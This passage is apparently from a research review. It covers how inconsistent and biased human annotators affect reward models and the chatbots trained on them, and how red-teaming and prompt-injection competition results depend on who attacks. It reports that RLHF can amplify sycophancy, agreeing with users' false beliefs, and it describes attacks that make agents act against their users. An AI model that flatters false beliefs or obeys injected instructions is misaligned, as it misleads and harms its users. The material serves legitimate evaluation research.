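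### Unstable answers or different questions?

This conclusion holds only if the inconsistent annotators gave different scores to the same chatbot answers. In PRISM, the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the rest, the answers differed, so the different scores might reflect the annotator's preferences.

The 44 identical cases are better evidence that scoring is unstable, but weak evidence about why. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common such cases are. They also sorted the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that rule. They would have classified a case the same way if the annotator cared whether a greeting was warm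 but moved the slider carelessly.

The PluriHarms pairs raise a different problem, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. If two prompts are equivalent and annotators are just inconsistent, the prompts' average scores should be about equal. This was true of two pairs: the questions about bank executives averaged 6.2 and 6.2, and the questions about security research averaged 48.2 and 49.3. But the two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Annotators as a group treated the first as worse, either because its wording sounded more alarming or because they saw a real difference in the request. The security pair is stronger evidence that individual annotators are inconsistent, since 22% of them gave its two prompts scores more than 30 points apart even though the averages were nearly equal.

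For each of the other four pairs, the researcher had predicted which prompt people would find more harmful, and the average scores matched every prediction. The combined scores therefore still tracked the content, however individual annotators were scoring.

The 18.6% figure comes from a looser measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's scores. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator gives five prompts about animal cruelty 90 points each, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how graphic they are. If the two annotators' scores vary equally overall, the second counts as less consistent, even if that annotator would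 give the same scores a year later.

This may also explain why the "consistent" annotators seemed stricter. An annotator who scores nearly everything in a harmful theme close to the maximum has a high average and little variation within the theme. The 13-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

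The flips came from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some prompts are so close to the dividing line between labels that almost any change of annotators could flip them, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen halves. The simulation therefore shows that the choice of annotators matters when there are five per prompt, but it gives little reason to think that missing preferences caused the flips.

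A better test would have each annotator score both identical and reworded prompts on a later day. If scores changed as much on the identical prompts as on the reworded ones, the annotator's judgement would be unstable. If they changed only on the reworded ones, wording would be the cause, and the researchers would still have to decide whether the new wording justified a different score.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a version for routine use that adds little work, in which 5% to 8% of each annotator's items are repeats, at least 20 items apart. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but an annotator whose true match rate is 80% could easily score from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats.

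### Order, fatigue and time pressure

Researchers can also repeat a comparison with the two answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, did this for 10% of its comparisons, and people kept their verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Annotators may reverse a verdict by mistake, so reversals indicate position bias only if they favour one position more than the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the response they saw later by 5.1%, possibly because it was fresher in their minds. Showing the answers in random order keeps this bias from favouring either model.

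AI raters can be more sensitive than people to response order. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI raters kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the responses were swapped, although the AI rater in PARIKSHA was about as consistent as the human raters.

The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions appeared on one screen, but 33.8% when they answered the questions in turn in one of the orders. Earlier items can also influence how annotators score later ones. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. This is one person's impression, but it could explain why someone might change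 a score without changing their standard.

Evidence on fatigue is harder to interpret. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana across eight batches. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell by more than 0.32 over the project. Two of them also began to give the same label in longer runs, as people might when they stop paying close attention.

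The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the annotators labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Fatigue alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The very high agreement might mean that people working at the same time discussed their answers, in which case 0.65 would be a better measure of how much they agree independently.

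Speed was not meaningfully linked to agreement in that study, which casts doubt on a common check for fatigue. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, logged how long annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories and cites one annotator's steady pace as evidence of reliable work. A steady pace makes rushing less likely, but an annotator can drift towards a different standard without speeding up.

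The closest evidence on time pressure comes from people making decisions with AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants assessed pathology images, and a measure of their reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while their confidence barely changed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found slightly lower accuracy under time pressure. Rushed annotators might also rely more on any AI suggestions they can see, but neither experiment tested whether people contradict themselves more often under pressure.

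### Ratings against comparisons

Changing the form of the question can also change the verdict. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' scores for responses shown one at a time with scores for the same responses shown in pairs. The two sets of scores implied different verdicts in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see two responses together. Ordinary slips and differences between annotators may also contribute.

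Coarse scales probably account for some of the conflict, since annotators may give two responses the same score but prefer one when comparing them directly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two responses had the same helpfulness score out of five, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Two studies with experts suggest that comparisons give a more dependable ranking than ratings do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, art experts judged the same 150 paintings both ways. Agreement between their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings for each quality, such as composition, which could have favoured comparisons. The researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

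In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers either scored answers against a detailed checklist or chose the better of two. When combined, the comparisons ranked the answers almost as intended, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the checklists. They also took less than half the time. The two methods differed much less on single judgements, where comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and checklists 54%, with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers set the intended order themselves, so the checklist scores may reflect real qualities that the three levels didn't capture.

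Comparisons can't show whether the better of two answers is any good. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* therefore combines them with ratings, taking the order from comparisons and fixing the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Neither study measured how often an expert would repeat the same judgement on another day.

### Could stressful work shift many annotators at once?

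The effects of order and fatigue may differ from person to person, but shared working conditions could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under sustained stress come to favour responses that immediately acknowledge emotions, validate unconditionally, and are slow to move on to advice.

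Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two possible sources of psychological strain in annotators who compare chatbot answers. Annotators might carry strain over from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive material for the same contractor, or the comparisons themselves might include distressing conversations about abuse or suicide. Evidence of such strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say they have no direct evidence of the proposed shift among people who compare chatbot answers.

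They argue that averaging judgements does not remove the bias introduced by people in a shifted state. If a share f of judgements comes from such people, and their state changes the chance of preferring one answer by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model can learn this bias.

Shared conditions may also make annotators' errors similar, so each extra person adds less information. For groups of n people whose judgements have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among annotators who supply preference data, so the example shows only how much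 it could matter.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Annotators increasingly prefer validating responses as their exposure to distressing content grows.
- The validating style in trained models is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models trained by different workforces under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- In conversations about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to redirection.
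- On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that AI companies hold. The other four concern trained models, where rival explanations are easy to find. For example, a company may have designed its chatbot to be warm. It would count against the hypothesis if annotators' preferences were stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, or if they didn't drift within working sessions.

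An experiment could test whether distressing material affects annotators' judgments by randomly assigning them to distressing or neutral material and then having them all judge the same pairs of answers. An ordinary test-retest check might miss the effect, because an annotator under the same strain both times could give the same shifted answer twice.

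## What does annotator variation do to the models trained on the labels?

Developers usually train a chatbot on annotators' choices in two stages. They first train a reward model on the choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, they also penalize the language model for drifting from its starting version, as Liu and colleagues describe. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Pooling many choices can average out variation between annotators, but training can amplify any variation that remains.

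### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose a share p of careful judgements would favour answer A over answer B, and each judgement flips with probability e, whichever answer it favoured. A then receives the judgements that favoured it and didn't flip, plus those that favoured B and did:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed preference falls to 0.68. A flip rate of 20% is realistic, since the three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied roughly that rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of p corresponds to a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so the flips shrink the gap from 1.39 to 0.75, though answer A still has the higher reward.

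Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If a fraction e of judgements flip, the lean away from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The lean keeps its direction as long as fewer than half of the judgements flip, but a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a slight lean as reliably as it could without flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

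Flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. Even if every careful judgement favours A, a 20% flip rate caps the observed preference at 80% and the reward gap at 1.39. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. In their small simulation with a single pair of answers, an ordinary reward model's preference settled near 80% when they flipped 20% of the labels and near 60% when they flipped 40%. A reward model trained on such labels will therefore underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

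### A shared bias can reverse it

Now suppose that 40% of unbiased judgements favour answer A, but 30% of annotators always choose A because it is longer. A gets all of their votes and 40% of the rest:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

The reward gap changes from −0.41 to +0.32, so the reward model now ranks the worse answer, A, first. If the same 30% of annotators had chosen at random instead, A would have received 43% and still ranked second. In this example, the order reverses once more than one annotator in six always picks the longer answer.

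Measuring agreement between annotators would probably not reveal the problem, because two annotators drawn at random would agree on this pair 52% of the time without the bias and 51% with it.

### One reward model for several criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a single reward model learns from annotators who follow different criteria. Such annotators don't flip labels at random, and they don't all lean the same way. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied.

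They prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and annotators who compare every pair of answers equally often.

Borda count can rank an answer first even when most people prefer another. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A in only 40% of comparisons but always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. If the organisers had left out C, which every annotator ranks below B, A would have won. Two teams with identical annotators could therefore train reward models that disagree because they showed the annotators different sets of answers.

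Random flips fit this result too. They change every answer's Borda count by the same formula as above, which leaves the order intact.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, where most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to penalize it.

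Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rewards rank answers by average benefit if the hidden influences act like independent noise of the same kind on every answer, which is roughly how slips behave. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't treat this as purely a defect, because a reward model that followed whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

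Their experiment used Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, without marking which criterion applied to each comparison. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to elicit harm, and how often its scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

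| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but ended up about midway between the other models on harmful prompts, a compromise neither group of annotators had asked for. The developers knew which criterion each annotator had used, so they could have kept the labels apart. But when annotators interpret "helpful" differently, as the psychiatrists in the mental health study did with "boundaries", nobody has a record of who used which meaning.

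Conflicting criteria may also push a reward model towards superficial features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. The paper gives this as an observation, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### How training amplifies a small lean

A reward model trained on biased choices is no more biased than the annotators were, but the language model trained with it can be more biased than they were. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false.

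When a developer maximises reward minus the drift penalty, the ideal result has a simple form. Training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If every response that agrees with the user earns Δ more than every response that corrects the user, then

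new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βΔ)

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5, and the original model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its responses. Training raises that share to 29% with β = 1, 65% with β = 4, and 97% with β = 10. A mild majority preference among annotators can therefore become near-certain behavior in the model. Preference training works because it amplifies the qualities developers want in the same way.

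More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it covaries positively with e^(βr) across the original model's responses. Under light optimisation, only the average reward gap matters. Under heavy optimisation, the highest-scoring responses dominate, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing responses score lower on average. Amplification also requires variation in the original model's responses, so a model that never agrees with a particular false belief will not start to do so through this mechanism.

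They trace the reward gap back to annotators' choices between an agreeing and a correcting response. The gap depends on the average log-odds of those choices, which gives extra weight to lopsided pairs. For example, if annotators favour agreement by 60% to 40% in nine pairs but reject it by 99% to 1% in a tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative. The reward then favours correction, even though agreement won nine of the pairs and 54% of all votes.

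The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

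This is good evidence for the second half of the mechanism, that reward affects behaviour. The evidence for a link to annotators is weaker, since the experiment didn't examine the people whose choices trained the reward models. A reward model might also score a false answer higher because it can't identify the true one. On most prompts, the correction received the higher reward.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators may favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistake, which is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. If so, having separate people judge the responses, as NVIDIA does, should produce less sycophantic models. The researchers did not test this.

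*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by Nie, Guan and colleagues, reports a case of over-optimisation in a live product, Meta's model for playing characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For version 12 of the 15 described, a reward model trained on user conversations predicted a win rate above 70%, but users' engagement fell when Meta released that version. It also used far more emojis. The team blamed overfitting to the reward model and afterwards tried to keep predicted win rates below 65%. No evidence links this failure to annotators in particular, but the same optimisation would have acted on any quirk the reward model had learned from them.

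### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose?

The standard experiment flips a known share of preference labels, trains a model on the result, and measures its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to the starting model's. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) established this design in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a small model of 770 million parameters. They treated a larger reward model's choices as error-free labels, then corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%.

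Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the data requirement derived above, which quadruples between 40% and 45%. Training still helped at 45% noise, but it made the model worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Gao and colleagues also found that the type of noise made no significant difference. They compared label flips at a constant rate, label flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and errors in the score of each answer. None of these favours a particular kind of answer, so the finding doesn't extend to a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers.

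Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and used GPT-5 as the judge. They tested reward models by having the starting model write 20 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. These are the win rates for ordinary training methods on Anthropic's dialogue data:

| Model and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, best of 20 answers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
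| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, best of 20 answers | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

Choosing the best of 20 answers depends only on their order, and randomly flipped labels would not change that order if data were unlimited. The losses in those rows therefore probably come from having too few labels to average out the flips, and from models fitting individual wrong labels.

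The first column doesn't represent clean data either. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers disagreed 37% of the time. If every disagreement counted as a flipped label, flipping another 40% at random would raise the rate to 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance. That may be why the smaller Qwen model's reward model did worse than no selection at all. But this overstates the error rate, because some disagreements reflect different standards or choices between equally good answers. The same is true of the 20–40% noise rates that Gao and colleagues cite for preference data, which also count disagreement as error.

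The damage from noisy labels varies a lot between experiments. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on Anthropic's data fell only from 84.5% to 79.6% when 40% of labels were flipped, averaged over ten training runs. The corresponding drop for Llama in the table is three times as large. The models and training settings differ between the papers, so there is no fixed relationship between the amount of label noise and the loss in quality.

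*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of safety labels and found that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips, more so than methods designed to tolerate noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made some comparisons more likely to be flipped than others, which is more realistic because people make more mistakes on hard items. Plain DPO again deteriorated quickly.

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor measure of such damage. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), added noise slightly raised one method's accuracy at predicting preferences but lowered the resulting model's win rate. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the method from fitting weak preferences too closely.

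Removing apparent noise can also improve a model. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, changing 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of summaries. Models trained with DPO on the edited labels beat the starting model more often than models trained on the original labels did. The paper concludes that the edits corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But the edits may also have replaced minority preferences with majority ones, and a win rate can't distinguish this from correcting mistakes if the judge shares the majority's preferences.

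### Training on labels that annotators dispute

Experiments that keep or discard disputed labels are more informative about annotators than experiments that flip labels at random, because real disagreement isn't random. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which chat response in each pair was more engaging. They trained reward models on different versions of the labels, then tested each model on one randomly chosen label per pair and on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

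| Training labels | Accuracy on random single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The choice of training labels made almost no difference, so disagreement among annotators barely affected the reward model. But the choice of test labels mattered a great deal. All three versions improved by about four points on unanimous pairs, and nearly all of this improvement disappeared when they were tested on single labels. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen label goes against the majority a third of the time, and no reward model can predict when. A developer who tested only on single labels might have concluded that the training had failed.

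Ali and colleagues got a different result with toxicity ratings. They used DPO to train seven models on the same ratings, combined in different ways, and had an AI rater score the toxicity of the models' answers. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the AI rater's scale, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority voting, 0.146 with one randomly chosen rating, and 0.039 with only the ratings on which everyone agreed.

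They conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. The amount of data could also explain the result, because people disagreed about 85% of the items and requiring consensus discards most of them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves only one rating per item and still did nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average of 2, 4 and 5 keeps some of the middle ground that a vote discards. Meta's annotators chose between two responses, so requiring unanimity there lost less information than requiring it on a five-point scale.

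### Do different annotators produce different models?

Flipping labels can't show what would happen if a developer hired different annotators. Ali and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. The differences below are averages over the seven models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

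| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings against men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' ratings against conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White participants' ratings against Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

In each comparison, the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly, such as women on toxicity, scored better. The ratings affected only the quality they described. Training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

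These differences are statistically clear but modest. Replacing men's ratings with women's changed toxicity by 0.035, while replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings changed it by 0.084. How a developer combines ratings may therefore matter more than which of these groups supplies them, at least for prompts about gender. The AI rater matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time, and its ratings may reflect a different standard for emotional awareness.

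The design leaves some doubt about why the models differed. Each participant rated only five of 1,761 items, so the two groups in a comparison rated partly different material. Models trained on ratings from any two sets of people will also differ somewhat by chance. A natural baseline would be the gap between models trained on ratings from two random halves of the same group.

Comparable studies are scarce. *RE-PO* (2025), for example, used a dataset that identifies its annotators, but it trained a single model on everyone's choices while estimating each annotator's reliability. No experiment described here gave two annotation companies the same pairs and protocol, then trained a model on each company's labels. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting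 annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

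## How much does a red-teaming result depend on who attacks?

An attack success rate measures the attackers as well as the model, because what a model writes depends on what the attacker wrote first. Two red teams therefore each produce their own material, whereas two annotation companies can be given the same pairs of answers to judge.

Suppose that skilled attackers succeed in 40% of their attempts against some model and everyone else succeeds in 5%. If everyone makes equally many attempts, a team that is 10% skilled reports

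0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5%

A team in which 30% of the attackers are skilled reports 15.5% against the same model under the same protocol. Someone who saw only the two figures might conclude that the second team tested a much weaker model.

The weights in this sum are shares of attempts, so the result depends on how the attempts are divided among members as well as on their skill. If the skilled tenth of the first team made half of the team's attempts, the team would report 22.5% with the same members.

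### Fifty people made most of Anthropic's attacks

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise is an early, detailed record of attackers' skill and effort. About 50 of its 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. They made more than 600 each on average, compared with fewer than 30 each for the rest.

Pay may have encouraged this. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so fast workers earned more per hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that some had submitted many near-copies of a single request. The other 17 workers came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

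To estimate each red teamer's ability, the researchers fitted a linear mixed model, here a regression that gives each person their own baseline. It predicted the harmfulness of the AI's worst reply in a conversation, as scored by a reward model. It also accounted for the AI model under attack, the harmfulness of the attacker's written plan, and the platform the worker came from. Some red teamers were clearly more effective than average and others clearly less effective. The main comparisons between AI models still held after controlling for these differences between red teamers. For example, models trained on human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other kinds were not.

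Attackers' own ratings are a poorer guide to ability, because attackers who score themselves generously appear more skilled. Red teamers reported success in about 35% of attacks. In a later review of 1,000 conversations, leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised agreement on whether attacks succeeded only from 0.49 to 0.55 (Fleiss's kappa). Attackers therefore rated their attacks somewhat differently from the reviewers, but the reviewers also disagreed with one another.

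The reward model's scores avoid the problem of red teamers rating their own attacks generously, but they still depend on the red teamers, because Anthropic trained the model on red teamers' choices of the more harmful of two replies. If the same 50 people made most of those choices, the scores reflect their idea of harm more than everyone else's.

The crowdworkers also left some weaknesses untested, and a success rate covers only the attacks people try. Anthropic staff, attacking the models informally, found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the crowdworkers' data. None of the crowdworkers' attacks involved writing computer code, although the models could write it.

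### What random assignment protects

Anthropic assigned red teamers to models at random, so each model should face a similar mix of skill. Suppose attacks succeed half as often on model B as on model A, for skilled and unskilled attackers alike. The team with 10% skilled attackers reports success rates of 8.5% for A and 4.25% for B, and the team with 30% reports 15.5% and 7.75%. Both teams find that B's rate is half of A's, but the team with more skilled attackers reports higher rates for both models.

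Random assignment can't settle that disagreement, because it balances the attackers between the models without making them resemble any wider group, such as the people who would attack a model after its release.

Even the comparison holds only for the team that made it if skill matters more against one model than another. Suppose model C stops almost every casual attack but gives way to experts, so that skilled attackers succeed 60% of the time and others 1%:

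| Team | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% skilled | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 30% skilled | 15.5% | 18.7% |

Both teams report their results correctly, but the first finds C harder to attack and the second finds it easier. The order reverses once skilled attackers make more than a sixth of the attempts. Anthropic's mixed-effects model could fail to detect such a reversal because it gives each red teamer the same baseline across all the AI models. Reporting success rates separately for skilled and less skilled attackers would reveal it.

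Anthropic built its two most heavily safeguarded kinds of model with data from earlier attacks on another model, so red teamers can't have had access to every model from the start. Those who stayed on had more practice by the time they attacked the later models. Practice would make those models look easier to attack, but the most heavily filtered one was still the hardest, so the timing probably doesn't undermine the results.

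### When attackers choose their targets

Participants in public competitions usually pick their own targets, and the prizes influence what they pick. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The organisers awarded $171,800 in prizes for total successes, speed, and being the first to succeed. Participants made about 900 attempts each on average, but few may have made close to that number. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions mix experts with beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same thing, so an average success rate can understate what human attackers can do.

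In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to make 13 AI models act against their users. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged about 4,800 each, while the others averaged about 80.

The 50 people with the most successes also accounted for about 88% of all successes. The 50 who made the most attempts can't have had a larger share of the successes, so as a group they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else. They may have chosen harder targets or experimented more.

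Concentration makes a large competition statistically smaller than it looks. A common measure of the effective number of contributors is

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where each w is one person's share of the attempts. If 464 people contributed equally, the result would be 464. With 50 people making 88% of the attempts, it is at most about 64. For Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers, it is at most about 77.

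Differences between attackers affect the error margin of a red-teaming result. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval seems to treat every attempt as independent. If attackers' personal success rates had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, then with 64 effective attackers, chance differences in who entered would move the overall rate by up to about 0.7 points either way, five times the published margin.

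Attackers' working habits also affect the success rate. Participants could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgement, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. The competition's headline rates are based on attempts, so participants who test many drafts before submitting lower them.

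A single person can also affect the results for many models. After the competition, the researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five such groups, and in four of them one person wrote every attack. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If its author hadn't entered, several of those models might have looked safer.

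### Did the attackers determine the ranking?

Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found no clear correlation between a model's rate and the number of people who attacked it, and conclude that the differences come from the models rather than from uneven attention from attackers.

The correlation is weak support for this because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a narrow range for finding a pattern among 13 models. The number of attackers is also a poor measure of their skill. In the worked example, the success rate nearly doubles though the team stays the same size.

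Other features of the competition support the conclusion better. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different random set of labels, so participants couldn't seek out a model by reputation. The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, except in scenarios that a model couldn't process. This largely removes the effect of who chose to attack which model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest success rate, at 2.5%.

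The order changed at the other end of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the competition, but its 45% in the replay was lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. The replay isn't neutral either, because most of its attacks had first succeeded against the weaker models, and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5.

The highest rate in the competition was 17 times the lowest. In the worked example, a team made up entirely of skilled attackers would report only eight times the rate of a team with none. Real differences in skill may be larger, but skilled attackers would have to be spread very unevenly across the models to explain a 17-fold gap. An uneven spread could much more easily reverse the order of two models with rates of 3% and 4%.

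### Attackers improve with practice

A person may attack better at the end of an exercise than at the beginning. The organisers of the 2025 competition added OpenAI's o3 late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Participants had presumably learned what worked by attacking the other models.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, observed this learning within a single session. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea to spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express stereotypes about people like them. Most struggled at first, then improved markedly after their first success. Fourteen of the 20 said they needed more time. A short session therefore includes many failed attempts by people who are still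 learning, and the same people would probably have a higher success rate after a full day.

The participants also differed in how they carried out the protocol. The researchers gave everyone optional examples to adapt, and most people kept these open throughout. One person ignored them and looked up academic papers on the subject instead.

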